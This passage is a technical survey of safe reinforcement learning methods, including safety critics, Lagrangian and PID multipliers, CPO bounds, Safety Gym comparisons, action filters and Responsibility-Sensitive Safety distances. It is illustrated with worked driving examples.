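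The proposed remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states from recent experience and adds an extra cost for being near them. It compares the current state with the ten most similar ones in this memory, so the added cost is higher where the learner has already reached unsafe states. MICE then adjusts the added cost to bring its estimates closer to the true cost. It greatly reduced violations in simulated navigation and never exceeded the cost limit in four simulated running tasks.

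Replacing the memory with a constant added to every estimate worked less well. Gao and colleagues found that a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the estimates need to be pessimistic for the right states. They acknowledged that collecting unsafe states is prohibitively expensive for autonomous driving and suggested building the memory from existing recordings, which brings back the problem of coverage.

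Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found that underestimating cost was the main obstacle when costs are rare. In simulated navigation, their critics did this early in training, and violations followed. Changing how the agent explored made little difference there. This result is persuasive because their method, COX-Q, was designed to control exploration.

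COX-Q uses several critics, each of which predicts a range of possible costs. It pools and sorts the predictions, then discards some of the lowest. If the pooled predictions are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.37, and dropping the two lowest raises it to about 0.53. On the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues had to stop discarding predictions because doing so could hinder learning when rewards and costs were rare. Instead, they used a pessimistic estimate from the high end of the predicted costs. They warned that the critics' predictions may be too similar in unfamiliar situations, because they all learn from the same pooled predictions.

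A simpler precaution is to train two critics and use the higher risk estimate, as Recovery RL did. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) does the same in its recovery policy for driving. Its cost discount is 0.99, so its critics account for costs much further into the future than Recovery RL's do. Two critics trained on the same data can still both underestimate the same danger.

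### The price of caution

Designers can add crashes to the critic's training data from recordings or a simulator, or they can make the critic default to the highest risk where it has no data. A simulator can produce any number of crashes, but a critic trained on them learns what is dangerous in the simulator, which may differ from what is dangerous on the road. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in a learned simulator can make a safety estimate too cautious in some places and overconfident in others. It proposes correcting the estimate as the robot moves by comparing the model's predictions with sensor readings, though this correction can begin only after the predictions have started to go wrong.

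A pessimistic estimate of risk doesn't require any crashes, but it discourages the learner from gathering the data that would show a new action to be safe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that stricter limits slowed learning. When Mani and colleagues later tested the same conservative critic, violations stayed low but the agent performed the tasks poorly.

Some methods are designed to be cautious only where evidence is lacking. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a method that makes value estimates pessimistic in states unlike those in the demonstrations and leaves them unchanged elsewhere. In four simulated tasks, the method had fewer violations than methods that infer the rules from the demonstrations. However, it earned somewhat less reward on tasks that involve a lot of interaction, as driving in traffic does.

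A false alarm usually only delays a laboratory robot, but on a road it can cause an accident. If a safety critic wrongly flags 1% of safe steps and the car makes ten decisions a second, the critic raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If the recovery policy brakes hard each time, another car will eventually hit the car from behind.

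## What do constrained policy methods promise during training?

Constrained policy methods change the policy itself until its average safety cost is within a limit, whereas safety critics and recovery policies intervene when a particular action looks dangerous. The most common constrained method, the Lagrangian method, guarantees at best that the policy will meet the limit by the end of training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) guarantees a ceiling on the policy's safety cost after every update, but at ordinary settings that ceiling is higher than the worst cost any policy could have. In practice, the policy can exceed the limit many times during training under both methods.

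### A penalty that adjusts itself

To solve a constrained Markov decision process, the Lagrangian method combines the reward and the cost limit $d$ in one objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total safety cost, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. The algorithm improves the policy a little, measures its average cost, and then adjusts the penalty:

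$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+K_I\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The designer chooses $K_I$, which sets how fast the penalty changes.

Suppose a simulated car may have at most 25 unsafe steps per episode, and $K_I$ is 0.02. As the car learns to drive faster, each policy update adds 10 unsafe steps per episode. Each unit of the multiplier reduces that increase by 10, so a multiplier of 1 would hold the number steady. The first policy drives cautiously and has 5 unsafe steps, the second has 15 and the third has 25. The multiplier is still 0 because no policy has exceeded the limit.

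The fourth policy has a cost of 35. The multiplier rises by $0.02\times 10=0.2$, which offsets only a fifth of the incentive to drive faster, so the next policy has a cost of 43. The multiplier then rises by $0.02\times 18=0.36$, to 0.56, and the cost still goes up.

| Policy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (limit 25) | 25 | 35 | 43 | 47 | 47 | 43 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
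| Multiplier after measuring it | 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 1.81 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 0.98 |

The multiplier reaches its correct value of 1 only when the cost is at its peak, almost double the limit. By the time the cost has fallen back to 25, the multiplier is 2, and the excessive penalty makes the car drive too cautiously again. The multiplier then falls, and by the eighteenth policy the cost is back up to about 35.

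The violations are part of how the method works, because a multiplier that starts at zero can rise only after a policy has exceeded the limit. A designer could start it high instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes testing a starting value of 1,000 on two simple tasks, where the policies stayed within the limit but could earn substantially less reward.

A multiplier that starts high also doesn't stay high, because it falls whenever the cost is low. In another of the paper's tests, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its cost then rose sharply, faster than the multiplier could adjust. The same could happen when a car suddenly learns to overtake.

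The average cost over one full cycle of the example is exactly the limit, 25, because the multiplier adds up every excess and subtracts every shortfall. If it ends a cycle where it started, the two must cancel out, unless it was stuck at zero for part of the time. About half of the policies in the cycle break the limit, but an average over all of training wouldn't show this. The cost rate proposed by Ray and colleagues is such an average, and they acknowledged that it can't distinguish a wildly oscillating run from a steady one.

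### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. The usual multiplier update is a form of *integral control*, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. Integral control is slow to start and slow to stop. Engineers commonly add a *proportional* term, which depends on the current error, and a *derivative* term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. The result is a PID controller, and Stooke and colleagues used one to set the multiplier:

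$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta=J_c-d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total of past excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

In the example, adding a proportional term with $K_P=0.05$ raises the multiplier at the first violation from 0.2 to 0.7. The cost peaks at 38 rather than 47, then settles just below 25 without a second swing. Seven policies in a row still exceed the limit, but their total excess is about half as large.

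The derivative term can raise the multiplier before any violation. In the example, the third policy's cost is exactly at the limit but 10 higher than the previous policy's. The other two terms would leave the multiplier at zero, but with $K_D=0.05$ the derivative term raises it to 0.5.

Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, where the ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated or overshot in most environments. In a task where a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, proportional control damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200 per episode, and the robot still earned good rewards. Adding a derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

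A large $K_I$ can also suppress the swings, but it makes the multiplier jump between extremes, which lowers the reward. In the four environments that Stooke and colleagues studied most closely, proportional control reduced the total excess cost over training for a wide range of $K_I$. This makes the method easier to tune, which matters because a bad setting would cause violations on a real machine.

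The PID method gives no guarantee about the cost of any policy during training. The proofs that Lagrangian methods eventually reach a policy within the limit assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues pointed out that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### How CPO limits a single update

CPO, which came three years before the PID method, instead estimates the cost of a new policy before the robot uses it.

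The prediction uses the *cost advantage* $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is how much more cost to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ than if it follows its current policy $\pi$ there. For a car approaching a closing gap, accelerating might have a cost advantage of 0.2 and waiting might have one of −0.1. The difference in discounted cost between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current one is exactly

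$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ describes how much of its time the new policy spends in each state, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. Nobody knows $d^{\pi'}$ until the new policy has driven the car. CPO therefore uses $d^{\pi}$, the states that the current policy visits, for which it already has data. The resulting estimate is called a *surrogate*.

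The surrogate is accurate if the two policies visit nearly the same states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* includes a proof of how far apart the states can be:

$$\big\|d^{\pi'}-d^{\pi}\big\|_1\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]$$

The *total variation distance* $D_{TV}$ measures how differently two policies act in a state. If the current policy merges with probability 0.5 and otherwise waits, and the new policy merges with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one different action can put the car in different states for the rest of the trip.

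Let $\epsilon$ be the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state, $\epsilon=\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)]\big|$. Combining the two results gives an upper limit on the new policy's cost:

$$J_c(\pi')\;\le\;J_c(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big]$$

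The middle term is the surrogate's prediction, and the last term bounds its error. If an algorithm kept the whole right-hand side below $d$ at every update, and the first policy met the limit, every later policy would too. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the last term is so large that the policy could hardly change.

CPO therefore drops the last term and uses a trust region instead. Each update solves

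$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\;\;&\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le(1-\gamma)\,\big(d-J_c(\pi_k)\big)\\
&\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta
\end{aligned}$$

The first line maximizes the reward advantage $A_r$, the counterpart of the cost advantage. The second keeps the predicted cost within the limit: its right-hand side is the room the current policy has left under $d$, scaled by $1-\gamma$. The third is the trust region, which limits the average *KL divergence*, another measure of the difference between two policies. For example, if a policy draws the car's acceleration from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared, one update with $\delta=0.01$ can shift the centre of that curve by about 0.14 metres per second squared in a typical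 state.

A standard inequality says that the average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ inside the trust region. Substituting this into the dropped term gives CPO's guarantee:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

### A ceiling above the worst case

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=1$, the fraction is $0.1414\times 0.99/0.0001\approx 1{,}400$, so the theorem guarantees that the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, even a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted total cost of at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, so the guarantee rules out no policy at these settings.

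A shorter horizon tightens the guarantee, but not enough for driving. With the same $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, the bound on the excess falls below the largest possible total only if $\gamma$ is under about 0.88. That corresponds to a horizon of roughly eight steps, or 0.8 seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

Smaller updates also help, but the excess shrinks only with the square root of $\delta$. To cut it from 1,400 to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$, the designer would have to make $\delta$ about two million times smaller. In the acceleration example, each update could then shift the centre of the bell curve by only 0.0001, so changing the car's typical acceleration by 1 metre per second squared would take about 10,000 updates instead of about 7.

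The bound describes the worst case, and the true excess is usually far smaller. The value of $\epsilon$ also tends to shrink as the two policies become more alike, so small updates are safer than the formula suggests for a fixed $\epsilon$. The theorem is a good argument for changing the policy gradually, but a designer can't use it to predict how many violations will occur.

### From the theorem to a working program

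The theorem also assumes that CPO solves its optimization problem exactly, with exact values for every quantity. The program that people actually run differs in several ways:

- **It estimates costs from samples.** Suppose the limit is 0.01 crashes per trip and a policy crashes on 2% of trips, twice what the limit allows. If the program measures the cost over 30 trips, it will see no crash at all about 55% of the time.
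- **It uses straight-line approximations.** The program treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the original conditions.
- **It may start from an unsafe policy.** If the current policy is far over the limit, there may be no policy within the trust region that meets it. The optimization problem then has no solution, and the guarantee does not apply.
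- **It sometimes has to recover.** When no solution exists, the program ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces the estimated cost. The policy may need several such steps, and it remains over the limit until they succeed.

To allow for these errors, the 2017 version of CPO added a safety margin. It trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, much as a safety critic does, and added that probability to the cost. The policy then had to keep this total within the limit.

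In one of the first experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In another, they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, and almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest. It usually enforced the limit better than a Lagrangian method with the same trust region.

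CPO also avoided the trouble with fixed penalties. When the four-legged robot had to run in a circle, a penalty of 1 led to huge constraint costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a workable trade-off by itself because it calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one.

### Safety Gym reversed the result

Two years later, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, a harder set of tasks. It has three simulated robots (a simple point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 environments. The obstacles change position at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorize a safe route.

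Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and a step had a cost of 1 if the robot did anything unsafe, such as touching a fragile object. The cost limit was 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm three times in each environment. They also trained two algorithms without a cost limit, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and made a Lagrangian version of each.

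The table shows averages over all 18 environments, as a share of what unconstrained PPO scored. "Excess" is how far the final policy's cost was above the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

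CPO's final policies exceeded the limit by 59% as much as policies trained without one. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, despite having no guarantee for individual updates. They also had a much lower safety cost over all of training, where CPO was supposed to have the advantage.

None of the algorithms learned to do these tasks safely. The Lagrangian methods complied with the limit but got low rewards as a result, particularly on Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's reward. They complied there mostly by not doing the task. CPO earned 55% of PPO's reward on Doggo, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's.

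The comparison was not entirely even. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results might not show any algorithm at its best. They also ran CPO without its safety margin. The margin might have reduced the excess, although in 2017 CPO had come close to meeting its limits without a margin.

Achiam, who led the work on CPO and helped develop Safety Gym and the PID method, gave a fuller explanation in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The Safety Gym results indicated that CPO had kept its surrogate within the limit, so Achiam inferred that the surrogate was a poor estimate of the real cost. The theorem bounds the size of that error only loosely. Achiam also wrote that the 2017 comparison suggested an edge for CPO but that the full story was complicated.

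Achiam was also careful about what Safety Gym can measure. Its hazards are crude versions of those real robots face. It can show whether a learning algorithm works as intended, but not whether a particular robot is safe to use.

### What the successors change

Later methods mostly keep the idea of small policy updates and change how they enforce the limit.

*Projection methods* split each update into two stages. PCPO (projection-based constrained policy optimization), from 2020, first improves the policy for reward alone and then moves it to the nearest policy that meets the limit. CUP and FOCOPS also work in two stages but need less computation. All three still estimate which policies meet the limit, so a poor cost estimate can lead to bad updates, as it did in CPO.

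*Barrier methods* make the penalty grow as the cost $J_c$ approaches the limit $d$. IPO (interior-point policy optimization) adds a multiple of $\log(d-J_c)$ to the reward. The size of this term's slope acts like a Lagrange multiplier. With a limit of 25 and a scaling factor of 1, it is 0.05 at a cost of 5, 1 at a cost of 24, and 10 at a cost of 24.9. Unlike in the basic Lagrangian method, the pressure to reduce cost builds before any violation.

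But the logarithm is undefined once the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues noted that barrier methods usually assume the policy already satisfies the constraint, which is a problem when the policy is untrained or the cost estimate is noisy. A *penalty method* called P3O avoids this by applying no penalty below the limit and a penalty proportional to the excess above it. It works from any starting point, but the penalty doesn't affect the policy until the cost has exceeded the limit.

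*Switching methods* have no multiplier. CRPO, from 2021, takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is over the limit. This is simple to program, but like the penalty in the Lagrangian method, the cost-reducing steps begin only after a violation.

### A reward for staying inside the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a penalty that works on both sides of the limit. They argued that earlier penalty and barrier methods act only after a violation. This is true of P3O but not of IPO, whose logarithm is already at work inside the limit. Their method, IP3O, applies the following function to $x$, the predicted excess over the limit:

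$$\text{CELU}(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,\big(e^{x/\alpha}-1\big) & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

The algorithm multiplies the result by a penalty factor $\eta$ and subtracts it from the reward objective. This is an ordinary penalty when the cost is above the limit, but the function is negative below the limit, so the policy gets a small bonus there. With $\alpha=1$, the bonus before multiplying by $\eta$ is 0.63 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 0.99 when it is 5 below. Reducing the cost further adds almost nothing to the bonus, so the policy has little incentive to become extremely cautious.

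The designer still has to choose $\eta$. Suppose the reward rises by 2 for each extra unit of cost. If $\eta$ is 1, the penalty never outweighs the reward, and the cost keeps growing. If $\eta$ is 4, the penalty and reward balance when the cost is about 0.7 below the limit, and even if $\eta$ is 200, they balance when it is only 4.6 below. An ordinary fixed penalty could leave the car parked if set too high. Here, a high $\eta$ reduces the reward very little, so a cautious designer can choose one.

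Hazra and colleagues proved that the final policy solves the constrained problem if $\eta$ is at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier. The example suggests this is only approximately true, because the policy stops slightly short of the limit when $\eta$ is larger than necessary. A second theorem bounds the error that the method's approximations can cause in the solution. It uses the same $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ as CPO's theorem, but it does not limit the cost of each policy during training.

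The IP3O paper compared its method with eight earlier ones, including CPO, PCPO, IPO and the PID method, and reported a better balance between reward and safety. IP3O starts penalizing the policy before its cost reaches the limit, so it should cause fewer violations than a penalty that starts at zero. But the penalty relies on an estimate of that cost, and an estimate that is too low makes an unsafe policy look compliant.

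### Limiting the cost of exploration

Most of these methods are *on-policy*, which means they learn from data gathered by the current policy and then discard it. Ray and colleagues pointed out the basic drawback that the learner must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. *Off-policy* methods store and reuse old experience, so they need less new data. However, they often explore by taking actions that the policy itself would not choose, and a limit on the policy's cost does not cover those actions.

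Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to limit the cost of exploration as well. The robot explores by shifting its usual action in a direction that looks more rewarding. COX-Q controls this shift in three ways:

- If the predicted cost is already above the limit, the direction must not raise the cost or lower the reward, according to the critics. COX-Q picks the permitted direction closest to the one it would otherwise have taken.
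- The shift must not take the predicted cost over the limit. If the limit is 5, the predicted cost is 3, and each unit of shift adds 4, the robot can shift its action by at most 0.5. If the cost is already too high and the shift would raise it further, the robot doesn't explore at all.
- If recent experience has cost more than the limit, COX-Q reduces the largest shift it allows.

Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking robots, with ten training runs for each. A robot could exceed a set speed limit on at most 5 of every 1,000 steps. COX-Q kept violations near or below this allowance during training, especially in the middle and later stages, and its final policies almost never exceeded the speed limit. Every other off-policy method went over the allowance during training on at least one robot.

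These results are better than those of most methods, but speeding is an unusually easy violation to learn about because the robot gets a signal at every step and can slow down at any time. The same method exceeded its limit early in the navigation tests described above, where violations are rare. An earlier method, CAL, had fewer unsafe events during training on simulated driving tasks.

COX-Q has no guarantee about the true cost. Its mathematical results show that it finds the best direction and the longest permitted shift, given the critics' predictions. Li and colleagues stated that training cost is not effectively controlled when those predictions are unreliable, particularly at the start of training. A learning car would also be most likely to crash at that stage.

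### Using the whole budget

By contrast, in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Fan, Zhu and colleagues criticized many methods as too cautious because they settle well below the cost limit. They proved that if the limit rules out the most rewarding policies, the best remaining policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. If its cost were lower, the learner could mix in a little of a more rewarding policy and earn more reward while still complying.

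BSPG splits each update into two parts. One part improves the reward in a direction that leaves the cost unchanged, at least for small steps. The other moves the cost towards the limit, whether the cost is above or below it.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and only the first affects the cost, at a rate of 1. The reward increases fastest in the direction $(3, 4)$. BSPG removes the part that affects the cost, which leaves $(0, 4)$. It then corrects the first parameter by, say, 0.1 for each unit between the cost and its limit. If the cost is 35 and the limit is 25, the correction is −1 and the update is $(-1, 4)$. If the cost is 20, the correction is +0.5 and the update is $(0.5, 4)$, which deliberately makes the policy less safe.

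This amounts to a Lagrangian method that recalculates its multiplier from scratch at every step, giving 4 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Because the multiplier doesn't depend on its earlier values, it can't lag behind the cost as it did in the simulated car example.

Fan and colleagues proved that the cost converges to the limit if the gradients are exact, the steps shrink at a suitable rate and changing the policy's parameters can always change its cost. The proof does not rule out costs above the limit before convergence, and it does not cover the practical version, which estimates its gradients from samples.

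Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on one navigation task, in which a point robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The task comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark than Safety Gym. BSPG earned more reward than CRPO and another recent method, ESPO, and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two stayed well below it. They did not claim that this ranking would hold in other environments.

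Holding the cost at the limit also leaves no margin for error. If the estimates are noisy but accurate on average, a policy aimed exactly at the limit will exceed it about half the time. With a limit of ten crashes a year, BSPG would aim for ten even if the car had already learned to drive with two.

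## Which methods can rule out a violation at every step?

Action filters can rule out a violation at every step, because they check every action and replace any that fails, but only if the filter's model of the car is accurate enough and other road users never do anything worse than the designer assumed. Neither condition is certain on a road, but a designer can make both true in a simulator, which helps to explain why some studies report no violations at all. Constrained policy methods can't rule out a crash on any one trip, because they limit violations only on average over many trips.

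### A safe action must always remain

The policy can be any neural network, even an untrained one, because the guarantee does not depend on which actions it proposes. The filter uses a model of the vehicle to predict where a proposed action could lead, assuming the worst case for other road users, such as the car ahead braking as hard as it can.

A method must keep the car in states from which it can still avoid a collision, not just rule out an immediate one. The car that approached a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second needed 25 metres to stop. At 10 metres it has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A filter that looked only one step ahead would have accepted every action that brought the car there. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that keeping a system in states from which it can recover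 guarantees safety, while keeping it in states that are not yet violations does not.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 47 methods with hard guarantees and set out the property they share. Let $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$ be the actions that the filter can verify as safe in state $s$. The filter accepts an action only if every state $s'$ that could follow satisfies

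$$s'\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s')\neq\emptyset$$

This kind of filter verifies an action only if the next state is not a violation and has at least one verified action available. A car that starts with a verified action therefore always has another one after it. The filter may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one. Rosolia and Borrelli's proof for racing used the same kind of argument, which no longer holds for SAVED because it replaced the exact model with a learned one.

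Filters differ in how they handle an unsafe proposal. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, but the filter can verify only braking at 2 or more. *Action projection* picks the closest verified action, which is braking at 2. *Action replacement* substitutes another verified action, such as braking at 8. *Action masking* removes the unverified actions beforehand, so the policy can choose only braking at 2 or more.

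### Learned intentions and a fixed planner

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a version of this design for their merging car. A neural network learns what they called Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle ("give way", "take way" or "keep your distance"). A planner that does not learn then turns the Desires into a path of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart.

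The planner searches for the path that best fits the Desires. For example, if a vehicle is labeled "give way", a path is penalized more if the car reaches the crossing point less than half a second after that vehicle. The path must also satisfy hard constraints: every point must be on the roadway, and none may be close to where another vehicle is expected to be at nearly the same time. A bad Desire might lead to a clumsy merge, but the planner should prevent it from causing a collision.

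This removes the need for an enormous crash penalty, since the network no longer has to learn about crashes. But the constraints apply to *predicted* positions, so they offer little protection if another driver acts unexpectedly. A one-second path can also be free of collisions but end where the car can no longer avoid one. For example, a car travelling at 16 metres per second needs two seconds to stop, even when it brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

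Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the network to imitate human drivers and then improved it in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning for ten rounds. They called the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software, and they showed videos instead of crash counts.

### How far behind is far enough?

A year later, the same researchers specified a worst case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argued that absolute safety is impossible because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent the car beside it from swerving into it. RSS instead requires a car never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others, with "reasonable" defined numerically.

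The simplest case is following another car. RSS assumes that the leader brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The follower takes a response time $\rho$ to react and may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder. If the follower's speed is $v_r$ and the leader's is $v_f$, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\Big[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\Big]_+$$

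where $[x]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula takes the distance the follower needs to stop and subtracts the distance the leader needs.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4. During the response, the follower travels about 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 25. The safe distance is $10.4+57.8-25\approx 43$ metres.

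If the gap falls below this distance, the follower must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The proof is by induction. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for this response to prevent a collision, so the follower either regains a safe gap or stops. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distances, including the one for two cars driving towards each other in one lane. With the numbers above and both cars braking at 4, that distance is about 136 metres.

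Changing one assumption at a time changes the following distance a great deal:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Follower takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| Follower does not accelerate while responding | 35 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Leader may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Leader may stop instantly | 68 m |

Suppose the follower keeps a distance of 43 metres, but the leader brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8. If the follower does no more than RSS requires, it hits the leader at about 6 metres per second. An error about the follower's own brakes is worse: if it can brake at only 3 instead of the assumed 4, perhaps because the road is wet, it hits the leader at almost 11 metres per second. Neither crash contradicts the theorem, which holds only when the assumed braking limits are correct.

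If a designer assumes that the leader might stop instantly, the follower has to treat every car ahead as stationary and stay 68 metres back. At this distance, a lane of five-metre cars carries just under 1,000 cars an hour, compared with about 1,500 at 43 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set the values, because the follower can't know how good the leader's brakes are. The guarantee is therefore partly legal, since a car that follows the rules may still be in a crash, but only if someone else breaks them.

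### Projecting the action onto a safe boundary

RSS defines a safe distance, but a filter also has to decide what to do with a proposed action. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a *safety layer* after the policy network to make the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint. The layer uses a learned model to predict a safety signal $c$, such as a temperature or a speed, one step ahead:

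$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

A small neural network calculates $g(s)$, which measures how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. If the signal must stay below $C$, the corrected action is

$$a^*=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\Big[\frac{g(s)^\top a+c(s)-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big]_+$$

Suppose a car must stay below 30 metres per second and is travelling at 29.8. The policy outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared for 0.1 seconds, which would take the car to 30.1. Here $g=0.1$, so $\lambda=(0.3+29.8-30)/0.01=10$. The corrected acceleration is $3-10\times0.1=2$, which takes the car to exactly 30.

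The calculation takes almost no time, but looking one step ahead works much less well for distance than for speed. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, and braking at 8 metres per second squared shortens this by only 4 centimetres. If the layer starts to correct the action only when the gap reaches its limit, it acts far too late. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by setting the limit a little inside the real boundary. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, this margin would have to be at least the 25 metres the car needs to stop.

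The formula also assumes that only one constraint matters at a time. This suits a robot near one wall, but a driver may have to brake for the car ahead while another car follows closely behind.

In four simulated tasks of keeping a ball or a spaceship away from boundaries, the learner with the safety layer never broke a constraint in ten runs per task. Without it, the learner broke constraints often, even when it received a penalty for going near the boundary. This result doesn't prove that violations are impossible. Krasowski and colleagues class the method as probabilistic because its learned model may be wrong. The violation count also excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to train the model for each task. Those episodes ended early if they reached a boundary.

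### Barriers that tighten as the danger gets closer

A *control barrier function* builds the need to slow down into the constraint. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in every state from which the car can stay safe. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(s)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The car may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as $h$ shrinks, and it may not cross it.

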